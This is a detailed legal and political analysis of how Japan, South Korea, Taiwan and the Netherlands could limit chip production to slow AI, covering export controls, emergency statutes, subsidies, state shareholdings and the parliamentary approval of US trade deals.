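Parliament passed the Act on Emergency Measures for Stabilizing Living Conditions of the Public in December 1973, when the oil crisis had pushed up prices and shoppers were hoarding toilet paper. Under the Act, the cabinet can designate an essential product for increased production if a shortage of it threatens daily life or the economy. Producers must then submit production plans, and the minister can instruct them to change them.

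The sanctions are weak. A producer that submits no plan can be fined up to 200,000 yen, about US$1,300. If a producer ignores the minister's instruction, the minister can only announce this publicly, according to Japanese Law Translation's English text of the *Act on Emergency Measures for Stabilizing Living Conditions of the Public* (1973).

A less familiar part of the act is closer to the power needed for a cap, because it lets the government limit companies' investment. When prices are rising and the government needs to restrain investment, the cabinet can designate a period of at least six months during which companies in the industries it names must report large machinery purchases in advance. The minister can then instruct them to postpone or reduce the investment. A similar rule covers large buildings.

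If new chip factories and data centres were driving up the cost of construction and electricity, a minister could lawfully ask chipmakers to delay expansion. This would not affect factories already running, and the only penalty for a company that refused would again be a public announcement. The minister would have to lift the restriction once inflation had eased, even if the danger from AI had grown by then.

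Only the rationing power has serious penalties. In a severe shortage the cabinet can allocate a product or restrict its use and resale, and can set penalties of up to five years in prison and fines of up to 3 million yen. In June 2025 the government used the act to ban people from reselling shop-bought rice for more than they had paid, according to an agriculture ministry notice of 13 June. If high-bandwidth memory were scarce, the cabinet could perhaps reserve it for hospitals or telephone networks and so keep it out of AI chips. As with the Dutch Distribution Act, this would work only while the shortage lasted.

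The agriculture ministry concluded that the 1973 act was too narrow to deal with food shortages and that a separate law was needed. It said in *食料供給困難事態対策法について* (2024) that the government can use the act only when prices in general are soaring, and cannot use it to instruct companies that do not already make the product.

### Export licences and the COCOM judgment

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act gives the government much firmer powers. In July 2023 the trade ministry, METI (formerly MITI), began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, including machines for cleaning wafers, depositing and etching layers, and printing patterns. Exporters follow a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and territories, including Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, but need individual approval for China. To limit the world's supply of machines, the government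 would have to withdraw the simpler procedure and refuse sales to buyers in those friendly places too.

Whether it could do so depends on the purpose of the act, which was the main issue in a case the Tokyo District Court decided in July 1969. The organisers of a Japanese industrial exhibition in Beijing and Shanghai had applied to export about 1,000 products. MITI refused 19 of them, mostly electronics, because of COCOM, an informal committee in which the United States and its allies made oral, secret agreements on what to keep from communist countries. The Beijing exhibition opened without the 19 products, the Chinese side cancelled the one in Shanghai, and the organisers sued the state for 1 million yen.

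At the time, the act allowed export restrictions only to balance international payments or to promote the sound development of trade and the economy. The organisers argued that MITI was using an economic law for a military purpose, and that the government should have concluded a treaty or passed a new law. The state replied that its reasons were economic, because if Japan broke the COCOM agreement, the United States might restrict Japanese imports or withhold technology, which would hurt trade. The judgment published by Courts of Japan sets out both arguments at length.

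The court agreed with the organisers on the law. It held that the ministry could restrict exports only for directly economic reasons, and that refusing exports in order to honour COCOM was unlawful. But the organisers got no money, because the state owes damages for an unlawful decision only if an official acted intentionally or negligently, and the court thought the minister had not been negligent.

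A future minister might be tempted to repeat the state's argument of 1969. Suppose the minister used the 1973 act to delay chip factories and said the aim was to control inflation, when it was really to slow AI. The judgment would give chipmakers a good precedent for challenging the delay. But if a company sued only for damages, the court might again agree with its argument and award it nothing.

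Parliament changed the wording only after a scandal over Toshiba Machine, which had sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools under a false description. American officials feared the tools would make Soviet submarines harder to detect. In December 1986 Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, went to Tokyo to demand an investigation, as Yamamoto recounts in *激震・東芝事件から３０年*. In 1987 parliament made international peace and security an explicit reason for requiring an export licence. Today's Article 48 is based on that reason, as shown in the text reproduced by CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that advises exporters.

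Another paragraph of Article 48 would suit a cap even better. It lets the government require approval for exports as far as necessary to carry out Japan's treaties "and other international agreements", or to contribute to international efforts for peace. If Japan joined an agreement on AI hardware, the cabinet could by order require approval for exports of etching machines or photoresist, and METI could stop approving them once they reached the yearly limit. The power has no fixed end date, and an agreement less formal than a treaty might be enough.

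Equipment makers could still argue that the ceiling was too strict. Article 47 permits exports with the minimum of restrictions. The export-control specialists Tagami and Morimoto still discuss the 1969 case when they consider the act's limits in *外為法による輸出管理をめぐる論点*. They also think that when officials demand a licence for an unlisted product, the government must justify the demand.

The ministry would have to define the machines precisely, as the case of Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of spray dryers, shows. Prosecutors charged the company and three of its people with exporting without a licence, then dropped the case just before trial because they doubted that the dryers were on the control list. By then, two of the three had spent nearly a year in detention and the third had died. In May 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled for the company in its damages suit, and the authorities did not appeal,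 according to CISTEC's commentary on the judgment (2025). After that, prosecutors would probably hesitate to charge anyone under a vague definition of AI equipment.

An export ceiling also would not cover machines sold within Japan to factories in Kumamoto, Hiroshima or Hokkaido. Companies might move production abroad to avoid the ceiling, though METI would sometimes have advance warning. Companies must already report certain technology transfers before signing a contract, including those that come with investment or contract manufacturing abroad. CISTEC (2025) lists the technologies covered, such as those for ceramic capacitors and carbon fibre. The government would need to add chipmaking equipment to that list for the reporting rule to apply to it.

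The same act lets the government screen foreign investors. In April 2026 ministers recommended that an Asian private equity fund abandon its takeover of a machine-tool maker, according to METI. An amendment enacted in May will also let ministers order an investor that breaks agreed conditions to sell its shares, according to National Law Review's *Japan’s Foreign Investment Law*. These powers could keep unwanted foreign investors from owning a chip company, but its owners would still decide how much it produced.

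### What the state would have to pay

Neither the 1973 act nor the trade act promises compensation to a company that loses sales, but the company could claim it under Article 29 of the constitution. A 1968 Supreme Court case involved a man who dug gravel on leased land beside the Natori River. After the authorities placed the land under flood-protection rules, he kept digging without the permit he now needed. The court upheld his conviction but said he might be able to claim compensation directly under Article 29, because he had put money into the business and might be bearing a special sacrifice for the public.

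Tokyo Electron could make the same argument about an export ceiling. The state could reply that the gravel digger had lost his whole business at that site, while a company under a moderate ceiling would keep most of its sales.

| Law | What the minister can do | Purpose | Duration | Compensation and court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Security Promotion Act | Approve and fund voluntary supply plans, ask for cooperation | Stable supply | No fixed limit | Subsidies; a company can challenge the withdrawal of approval |
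| 1973 act, production | Instruct producers to change their plans | Ending a shortage | While the shortage lasts | No compensation clause; the only sanction for refusal is publicity |
| 1973 act, investment | Instruct companies to postpone or shrink investment | Controlling inflation | At least six months | No compensation clause; the only sanction for refusal is publicity |
| Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Refuse exports | Peace and security, treaties, the economy | No fixed limit | No compensation clause; a company can ask a court to annul a refusal |

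### Subsidies that require companies to keep producing

Japan has promised TSMC up to 476 billion yen for its first factory in Kumamoto and up to 732 billion yen for the second. It also supports the Hiroshima plant of Micron, the American maker of high-bandwidth memory. Kioxia, another recipient, makes flash memory, which data centres use for storage.

Japan's subsidy conditions push companies to keep producing, which is almost the opposite of a cap. Under the scheme for advanced logic and memory chips, a company must plan to produce for at least ten years and to help raise output when chips are scarce, according to METI's chip policy, *半導体に係る安定供給確保を図るための取組方針* (2023). The ministry applies similar rules to older chips, materials and equipment. Companies funded for these must also release stocks in a shortage and keep investing in capacity or research.

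TSMC could cut output in Kumamoto by a fifth and still meet its duty to keep producing, which doesn't require running at full capacity. A cap would conflict more with the duty to help in a shortage, because it could create a shortage in which the company had promised to make more. METI would have to release companies from that promise before it could ask them to make less.

METI could also write a limit into future subsidies. In its policy for older chips, materials and equipment, it warns companies that talks with a foreign government may lead to extra conditions based on that government's laws. Adding a condition based on a treaty would be a small step, but the ministry would have trouble imposing one on a company that had already received a subsidy on other terms.

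A company would obey any such limit only to the extent that it feared having to repay the subsidy. The 476 billion yen subsidy for the first Kumamoto factory equals roughly three weeks of TSMC's 2025 profit, so TSMC could afford to repay it and ignore the limit. Rapidus could not afford to repay its subsidies, so it would have to comply.

### The state's shares in Rapidus

Rapidus aims to start mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido in 2028. In February 2026 METI planned to invest 100 billion yen in the company and had budgeted another 150 billion. More than 30 private companies were putting in 160 billion. The government wanted private managers to lead, so it took most of its stake in shares that normally carry no votes. After the first payment it held 11.5 per cent of the votes.

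If the business deteriorates, the state can convert these shares into voting ones, which would give it about 40 per cent of the votes after the first payment and about 60 per cent after the second. It also holds a golden share that lets it veto the choice of chief executive, mergers and alliances, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus*. The reported vetoes do not cover output.

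The veto over alliances could still affect output indirectly. Rapidus relies on IBM for its 2-nanometre process and needs large customers to fill its factory. If the government blocked a partnership with an AI chip designer, Rapidus would probably make fewer AI chips. An ordinary customer order, however, would hardly count as an alliance.

Japanese company law would allow a stronger golden share. A company can give one class of shareholders a veto over board decisions, so Rapidus could add its yearly production plan to the decisions the state can veto. The state could then reject every plan above an agreed limit. But this would require changing the company's articles, which generally takes two-thirds of the votes cast, so even with 60 per cent of the votes the state would need some private shareholders to agree.

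With 60 per cent, the state could appoint and dismiss directors by itself. But, as at Samsung, private shareholders such as Toyota and Sony could sue directors who held back production to please a minister. Minoru Shimamoto, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, doubts that a government taking the lead in a company can control every aspect of its management.

The government could limit Rapidus most simply by ending its funding. The company has no large commercial business yet and needs much more capital to reach mass production. No court is likely to order the state to buy more shares. Ending the funding would keep a future competitor small, but it would not reduce the number of AI chips the world makes today.

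It would also be an embarrassing retreat for Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government, which, according to News On Japan's *Japan Politics Daily*, has announced a 14-year plan for about 370 trillion yen of public and private investment in AI, chips and other strategic industries. Rapidus is the best-known chip project the government supports.

### How industry and workers might respond

Japan's equipment makers accepted the 2023 controls without much public protest, partly because they lost little. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose to more than 40 per cent in the year to March 2024, as Chinese factories bought older types of equipment that needed no special licence. The company's lack of protest, like ASML's, is therefore poor evidence of how it would react to a worldwide ceiling.

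Suppliers of chip materials have had a worse experience. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, the government tightened licensing for photoresist, hydrogen fluoride and a special plastic film sold to South Korea, citing security. Exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell sharply, and Korean chipmakers looked for suppliers at home. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, but some of the lost business did not return. Materials companies would therefore want proof that a cap bound their foreign competitors before supporting it.

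Other manufacturers worry about retaliation. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Toyota had privately warned officials that China might cut off critical minerals if Japan tightened its chip controls further. Toyota also owns part of TSMC's Kumamoto venture, and it would want enough chips for its cars even if China joined the cap.

Keidanren, the largest business federation, supported the Economic Security Promotion Act in 2022 but wanted regulation kept to a minimum. Officials tend to listen to such requests. When an advisory council proposed new controls on technology transfers in 2024, it considered the burden on industry and recommended covering only high-risk transactions, according to CISTEC's review of the year's export-control policy (2026). Business would probably press for a similarly narrow cap, perhaps one limited to equipment for the most advanced chips.

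The prefectures that host factories would lose more from a freeze than most of Japan. Soon after taking office in 2024, Kumamoto's governor, Takashi Kimura, began campaigning for a third TSMC factory, although residents were already worried about traffic and groundwater. Hokkaido has similar hopes for Rapidus. A freeze might relieve some residents, but it would disappoint the towns that have planned roads, housing and schools around further growth.

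Unions would probably be the least vocal opponents of the cap. Most Japanese unions represent the employees of a single company and bargain over pay each spring, and no union is publicly known to have campaigned against the 2023 controls. The law would not protect a strike against the cap itself, because the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the constitutional right to strike does not cover strikes with political aims.

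Unions would be in a stronger position if a company tried to dismiss people. Japanese courts consider whether the dismissals are necessary, whether the employer tried to avoid them, and whether it chose the workers fairly and consulted them. Companies therefore usually cut overtime and move staff to other work first. The state already pays part of the wages when a downturn forces a company to put employees on leave, and it could extend that scheme to factories that a cap had left partly idle.

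## Parliamentary approval: trade and investment deals as a test

A lasting output cap would need a new statute in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The international agreement behind the cap might need a separate vote, because parliaments help decide what a state may promise other states. None of the four parliaments has voted on anything like a cap. But since 2025 the United States has made large trade or investment deals with South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, and each of those three governments had to decide how much of its deal to put to a vote.

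### When an agreement needs parliament

Article 60 of South Korea's constitution requires the National Assembly's consent for certain treaties, including those that restrict sovereignty, place a significant financial burden on the state or the people, or concern legislative matters, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ruling and Opposition Parties Clash Over Tariff Negotiation Ratification at Finance Committee*. A cap treaty would concern legislative matters, because the government would need a law to carry it out. A majority of the members present can approve a treaty if more than half of all members attend.

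Article 63 of Taiwan's constitution gives the legislature the power to decide on treaties. In Interpretation 329 (1993), the constitutional court held that an agreement's name does not determine whether it is a treaty. The government must submit an agreement to the legislature if it has a ratification clause, or if it has legal effect and directly concerns important national affairs or people's rights and duties. Agreements of the second kind are exempt if the legislature authorised them beforehand or they merely repeat existing law. A 2015 act on concluding treaties turned these requirements into detailed rules. If the legislature amends a bilateral agreement, the government must renegotiate it.

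In Japan, Article 73 of the constitution requires the cabinet to get approval from the Diet, the country's parliament, before or after concluding a treaty. In February 1974 the foreign minister, Masayoshi Ohira, told a Diet committee that this rule covers agreements that require legislation, agreements that commit the state to spending it has not already authorised, and politically important agreements that need ratification. The cabinet can conclude other agreements alone. If the upper house rejects a treaty or fails to act within 30 days, the lower house's approval is enough. An ordinary bill is harder to pass without the upper house's support, because the lower house needs two-thirds of the votes cast to override it.

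Under Article 91 of the Dutch constitution, no treaty binds the country without parliament's approval, apart from exceptions set by law. Approval can be tacit. The government sends the text to both houses, and the treaty counts as approved unless either house, or a fifth of its members, asks within 30 days for a bill to approve it. The opposition could easily find the 30 lower-house members or 15 senators needed to request a bill for a treaty that limited ASML.

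| Country | Seats of the governing parties | Could they approve a treaty alone? |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 161 of 300, or 186 with allies | Yes |
| Taiwan | 51 of 113 | No |
| Japan | About 350 of 465 in the lower house, about 120 of 248 in the upper house | Yes, because the lower house prevails |
| Netherlands | 66 of 150 in the lower house, under a third of the Senate | No |

The Korean figures come from Herald Business' *PPP wins TK, Gyeonggi Pyeongtaek-eul; Han Dong-hoon takes Busan Buk-gu Gap* and show the seats after the June 2026 by-elections. The other figures reflect the most recent elections. South Korea's pro-government bloc has 186 votes, so it can also end a filibuster, which takes 180.

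Japan's ruling coalition has enough seats in the lower house to override the upper house on the statute too. Taiwan's DPP would need votes from either the KMT or the eight members of the TPP. The Dutch coalition of D66, the Christian Democrats and the VVD is ten votes short in the lower house and would need even more votes from other parties in the Senate.

### The EU's part in a Dutch treaty

The Netherlands cannot make trade agreements by itself, because EU member states have given the EU exclusive power over trade policy. For a pure trade agreement, the member states' governments usually decide by qualified majority, the European Parliament consents, and national parliaments do not vote. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an agreement with Singapore went beyond this power in a few areas, including investor-state arbitration. If the EU and its member states conclude an agreement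 together, known as a "mixed" agreement, each member state ratifies it under its own constitution.

A promise to limit ASML's worldwide exports would be mostly trade policy, which is the EU's responsibility. A promise to limit what ASML makes in Veldhoven to prevent an AI catastrophe would look more like arms control, and national security remains the member states' responsibility. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 raised the same problem, because it regulates exports but only states can join it. In 2014 the Council of the EU, with the European Parliament's consent, authorised the member states to ratify it. A cap treaty could follow that route, but other European governments would then have a say before the Dutch parliament voted.

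Parliamentary approval of a trade agreement can take years, as it did in the Netherlands for CETA, the EU's agreement with Canada. The EU and Canada signed CETA in October 2016. The Dutch lower house approved it in February 2020 by 72 votes to 69, after opponents criticised its investment tribunals and its possible effects on farmers and food standards. The government lacked a majority in the Senate, which approved the agreement by 40 votes to 35 in July 2022, after the Labour Party changed its position.

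CETA passed the Dutch lower house by only three votes, although it removed tariffs for Dutch exporters. The delay in ratifying it did little damage because most of the agreement had applied provisionally since 2017. A cap on ASML's output could not apply provisionally, because a minister would have no lawful means of making the company build fewer machines until parliament had passed a statute.

### South Korea's US$350 billion memorandum

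South Korea and the United States announced their deal in July 2025 and signed a memorandum of understanding on 14 November. South Korea promised to invest US$350 billion, including US$150 billion for shipbuilding, in return for lower American tariffs. The United States chooses the projects. Once the investments break even, it also receives 90 per cent of the returns, according to the Korea Economic Institute of America's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026).

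#### Did the memorandum need ratification?

In the Assembly's finance committee on 17 November, Park Dae-chul of the opposition People Power Party argued that the Assembly had to ratify the memorandum under Article 60, because the total came to about 510 trillion won and taxpayers would bear the risk. The finance minister, Koo Yun-cheol, replied that the memorandum is described in its Article 25 as an administrative agreement that creates no legally binding rights or obligations. He said ratification would bind South Korea but not the United States.

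The government instead proposed a special act to carry out the memorandum. Song Eon-seok, the opposition's floor leader, called this "the height of contradiction" because he saw no reason to pass a binding law for a non-binding agreement (Asia Business Daily, *First Budget of the Lee Administration... Populist Spending Will Be Removed*, 2025).

The government could easily answer Song. The memorandum concerned what South Korea owed the United States, while the act would govern how Korean officials raise and spend public money. Park's objection is harder to dismiss. Article 60 exists partly so that the Assembly can control large financial commitments, and a government can commit the country to enormous costs without calling the agreement a treaty. South Korea may decline to fund a project, but the United States may then raise tariffs, so the memorandum is much less voluntary in practice than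 in law.

#### The tariff threat and the special act

The memorandum gave the ruling Democratic Party a reason to hurry. Asia Business Daily reported that the tariff cuts would apply from the first day of the month in which the bill reached the Assembly. The party introduced it on 26 November, four days before the month ended.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | The Democratic Party introduces the bill |
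| 26 January 2026 | Donald Trump threatens to raise tariffs from 15 to 25 per cent |
| 4 February 2026 | The two main parties agree to set up a special committee |
| 24 February 2026 | Party disputes stall the committee's work |
| 9 March 2026 | The committee passes the bill unanimously |
| 12 March 2026 | The Assembly passes it by 226 votes to 8, with 8 abstentions |

Trump justified his threat by complaining that the Assembly had not approved the deal, according to Boak and Kim's *Trump threatens to hike tariffs on South Korea* (2026). Each Korean party took this as support for its own position. Han Byung-do, the Democratic Party's floor leader, argued that Trump must want the law, not ratification, because he had used the word "enact". Song said the threat showed how fragile the agreement was and again asked for a ratification vote, according to Asia Business Daily's *Woo Wonsik Responds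 to Trump's Criticism of Legislative Delay* (2026).

In February the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency law. The Korean Assembly still passed the act, because Washington was already investigating its trading partners under a different law. After the vote the speaker, Woo Won-sik, said he hoped the act would reduce the tariff risk, according to JURIST's *South Korea commits $350 billion to US strategic industries* (2026). The whole process took 106 days. The opposition never got the ratification vote it wanted, but nearly all its members who took part supported the law.

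#### What the Assembly added

The act set up a state corporation to manage the money and limited its direct funding to US$20 billion a year. It also created a risk management committee and had ministries check whether each project could pay for itself. A subcommittee of the Assembly may approve a project that fails this test if national security or supply chains require it, as the Korea Economic Institute of America's *The $350 Billion MOU Moves Forward After South Korea Passes Investment Act* (2026) explains.

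These conditions differ slightly from the memorandum's. The memorandum treats a project as commercially reasonable if an American committee believes in good faith that it will earn back principal and interest. The Korean act requires South Korea's own expected share of the returns to cover principal and interest. UPI's *South Korea faces limits on choosing $350B U.S. investments* reported in November 2026 that the two governments could therefore disagree about the same power station while each followed its own text.

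Parliamentary control has also been uneven in practice. In September the industry minister briefed an Assembly committee on the first project, a gas-fired power plant in Texas estimated to cost US$22.3 billion (Lee (2026), *Korea selects Texas power plant as 1st US investment project*). The Korea-US Strategic Investment Corporation then sent US$2.4 billion for a project before its risk management committee had held a required meeting. Members of both main parties criticised this at an audit in October (Lee (2026), *Korea-US Strategic Investment Corp. grilled over risk management*).

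Passing the act did not end the American pressure either. The same month, Trump said that if the Koreans did not want to invest in a proposed gas project in Alaska, he would "just charge them more" (The Korea Times' *S. Korean envoy reaffirms Seoul's conditional approach to proposed Alaska LNG project* (2026)).

A bill to cap memory output would give the Assembly the same chance to add conditions. Members might insist on compensation for Samsung's suppliers, or on suspending the cap if Chinese factories exceeded their own cap. The other governments would then have to decide whether South Korea was still keeping the agreement.

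### Japan's US$550 billion memorandum

The Japanese government did not submit its investment memorandum with the United States to the Diet for approval. Japan had promised to invest US$550 billion in July 2025, and its negotiator, Ryosei Akazawa, signed the memorandum in Washington on 4 September. The United States cut its tariff on Japanese cars from 27.5 to 15 per cent, according to CSIS's *New Documents Reveal Next Steps for U.S.-Japan Trade Deal*. Under the memorandum, Trump chooses the projects, and Japan has 45 days to provide the money or face higher tariffs.

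Akazawa gave the same reason for avoiding a vote as Koo later did in Seoul. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Japan says ‘no discrepancies’ with US on investments* (2025), he called the memorandum an administrative document, neither a treaty nor legally binding. He also expected only 1 to 2 per cent of the total to be actual investment, and the rest to be loans and loan guarantees.

Under Ohira's second category, the Diet must approve an agreement that obliges the state to spend money the Diet has not already authorised. A document that imposes no legal obligation falls outside that category, however large the sum. The tariff clause again weakens this argument. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said tariffs would go "back up" if Japan did not keep to the terms (Bloomberg Law's *Japan Risks Tariffs Hike If It Shuns Trump Investment Picks* (2025)).

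Japan could also begin financing projects without a special act like South Korea's. Its state-owned Japan Bank for International Cooperation already financed projects abroad. Chou, an analyst at the Hudson Institute in Washington, explained that the cabinet amended an ordinance to widen the kinds of project the bank could support in rich countries. The Diet still votes on the bank's budget every year but has less say over individual projects than the Korean Assembly does.

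Mikishi Daimon, a Communist member of the Diet, asked whether the government had to report projects to parliament before discussing them with the Americans, as South Korea's government must. Akazawa, by then the industry minister, said it did not, according to the party's English-language newspaper, Japan Press Weekly.

### Taiwan's trade agreement with the United States

In January 2026, Taiwan's cabinet said that any reciprocal trade agreement with the United States would need the legislature's approval (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal requires legislative approval*, 2026). The two sides signed the agreement, the main deal between them, on 12 February. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), it sets a 15 per cent American tariff on Taiwanese goods, with many exemptions, and requires Taiwan to lower or remove 99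 per cent of its tariff barriers to American goods.

Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun promised to send the legislature the agreement, a separate memorandum on investment and an assessment of their effects. Officials hoped that the cabinet would approve the package by the end of February and that committees would start work on 12 March. The Taipei Times reported that both opposition parties had pledged to speed up the review.

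The US Supreme Court upset this timetable by striking down the tariffs that the agreement was supposed to reduce. Some opposition members wanted to renegotiate, and the cabinet began to consider whether to submit the agreement at all (Taipei Times). In March the cabinet postponed submitting it.

#### What each party wants

The KMT had already demanded in January that the government submit every agreement it signed with the United States. Johnny Chiang, the party's deputy speaker, said the legislature would play the "bad cop" in reviewing the deal, according to TVBS News' *Opposition fires warning shot on Taiwan-U.S. trade pact* (2026). After the signing, the KMT promised to set up a group to supervise the review. It warned that more American imports could endanger food safety and hurt workers in farming, carmaking and health care (Focus Taiwan). The TPP supports closer economic ties with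 the United States, but its leader called for new talks after the court's ruling.

The DPP sees the agreement as protection against worse tariffs. In late November, when the Trump administration was about to publish its investigation into excess industrial capacity, the party felt confident because the agreement had fixed Taiwan's rate at 15 per cent. *在野籲謹慎應對美301調查報告* (應, 2026) reported that the KMT and the TPP urged the government not to let the local elections delay its response.

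These positions suggest hard bargaining more than outright rejection. The KMT has also let American trade deals through before. In July 2023, when the DPP had its own majority, a joint meeting of six committees approved an earlier agreement with the United States. The KMT settled for a proposal that the cabinet consult legislators and experts before agreeing to the remaining parts (Taipei Times).

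#### Where the agreement stood in December 2026

Nearly ten months after the signing, the cabinet had still not submitted the agreement to the legislature. The American report, published on 25 November, recommended keeping Taiwan's rate at 15 per cent. Cheng said the next day that the government would submit the agreement and the investment memorandum once the United States had completed its procedure and confirmed that rate, according to Newtalk's *美車何時進口零關稅？* (2026). The American authorities plan a hearing on 25 January 2027, and Cheng expects their final report in January or February (UDN).

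The treaty act gives the negotiating ministry 30 days to send an agreement to the cabinet, but it sets no deadline for the cabinet to send it to the legislature. The cabinet has not yet asked for the opposition's votes on the agreement, so the opposition has not blocked it. A Taiwanese government that had signed a cap treaty could also wait for a better moment, such as the months after a legislative election. Other members of the coalition might not accept the delay if their own factories were already producing less.

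Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economy minister, said that after approval the agreement must take effect, and the legislature must then amend the law on tariffs, before American cars can become cheaper in Taiwan.

In The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, Kung linked the planned limits on AI chip exports to the agreement. The ministry can impose these limits without waiting for a vote, because it can already add goods to its control list.

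### The services pact that protesters stopped

A majority in the legislature does not guarantee that an agreement will pass. In June 2013 the government of Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, signed a pact with China that would open service industries such as banking, printing and tourism to each other's companies. His party, the KMT, held a clear majority. Agreements with China fall under a separate law from other treaties, and the cabinet first claimed that the legislature only had to take note of the pact. The parties in the legislature then agreed to review it and vote on it clause by clause.

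On 17 March 2014 the responsible committee's KMT chairman took about half a minute to declare that the time for review had run out and that the pact would go to the full legislature. Students broke into the chamber the following evening and stayed for more than three weeks. Their protest became known as the Sunflower Movement, and hundreds of thousands of people rallied in support. The missing clause-by-clause review set off the occupation. The committee had finished its public hearings a week earlier, although the Stimson Center blames the government for skipping required hearings.

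The students left after the speaker, Wang Jin-pyng, promised that the legislature would pass a law on supervising agreements with China before considering the pact again. It has never passed such a law, and the pact has never taken effect. The protesters had some luck, because Wang, though a KMT member, was a rival of the president, who had tried to expel him from the party the year before.

Many protesters feared that the pact would give Chinese companies influence in Taiwan. A treaty capping chip output could easily arouse the same suspicion, even though it would not let Chinese companies in, because Beijing would have helped set the limit on Taiwan's most important industry. If the government hurried the treaty through a committee, opponents would also have reason to object to the procedure, and even supporters of the cap might agree with them.

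### Agreeing to a cap and enforcing it

If the chip-producing countries recorded a cap in a non-binding memorandum, the South Korean and Japanese governments could say that it needed no approval, as they did about their investment deals. The Dutch government could argue that Article 91 applies only to treaties. Taiwan's cabinet could point out that Interpretation 329 concerns agreements with legal effect, but that argument would look odd after its promise to submit even the investment memorandum.

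Parliament's approval of an agreement allows the state to bind itself to other states, but it would not give a minister power over a factory. Officials who want to give orders to a company, or fine it for disobeying, need authority from domestic law. South Korea had to pass an act because no existing body could raise and spend the money the country had promised. Japan at first needed only an ordinance because the Diet had long ago passed the law on the country's state bank. None of the four countries has an existing law that could be used in the same way to impose a lasting limit on chip output.

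A binding treaty would probably not replace the statute either, even in South Korea, where the constitution gives approved treaties the force of domestic law. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is addressed to governments and does not set a quota for SK hynix, a fine for exceeding it or a way to appeal against the official count.

A government that avoids a treaty vote by signing a non-binding memorandum could end up with less power. South Korea's industry minister can restrict exports to meet treaty obligations, but could not use that power under a memorandum, which creates no such obligations. Taiwan's export quotas could face the same objection. Japan is better placed because its trade act may also cover less formal agreements.

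The United States could try to enforce a memorandum on chips with tariffs, as it does with the investment deals. But the tariff threat that moved the Korean Assembly to act in 2026 would be too small to secure a deep cut in chip output. South Korea sells the United States roughly US$120 billion of goods a year, so an extra ten percentage points of tariff on all of them would come to about US$12 billion. Based on the government's estimate of what a Samsung strike would cost, cutting the company's chip output by a fifth would cost about 73 trillion won (US$49 billion) a year if prices stayed the same. Legislators who cared only about the money would therefore prefer the tariff to the cut.
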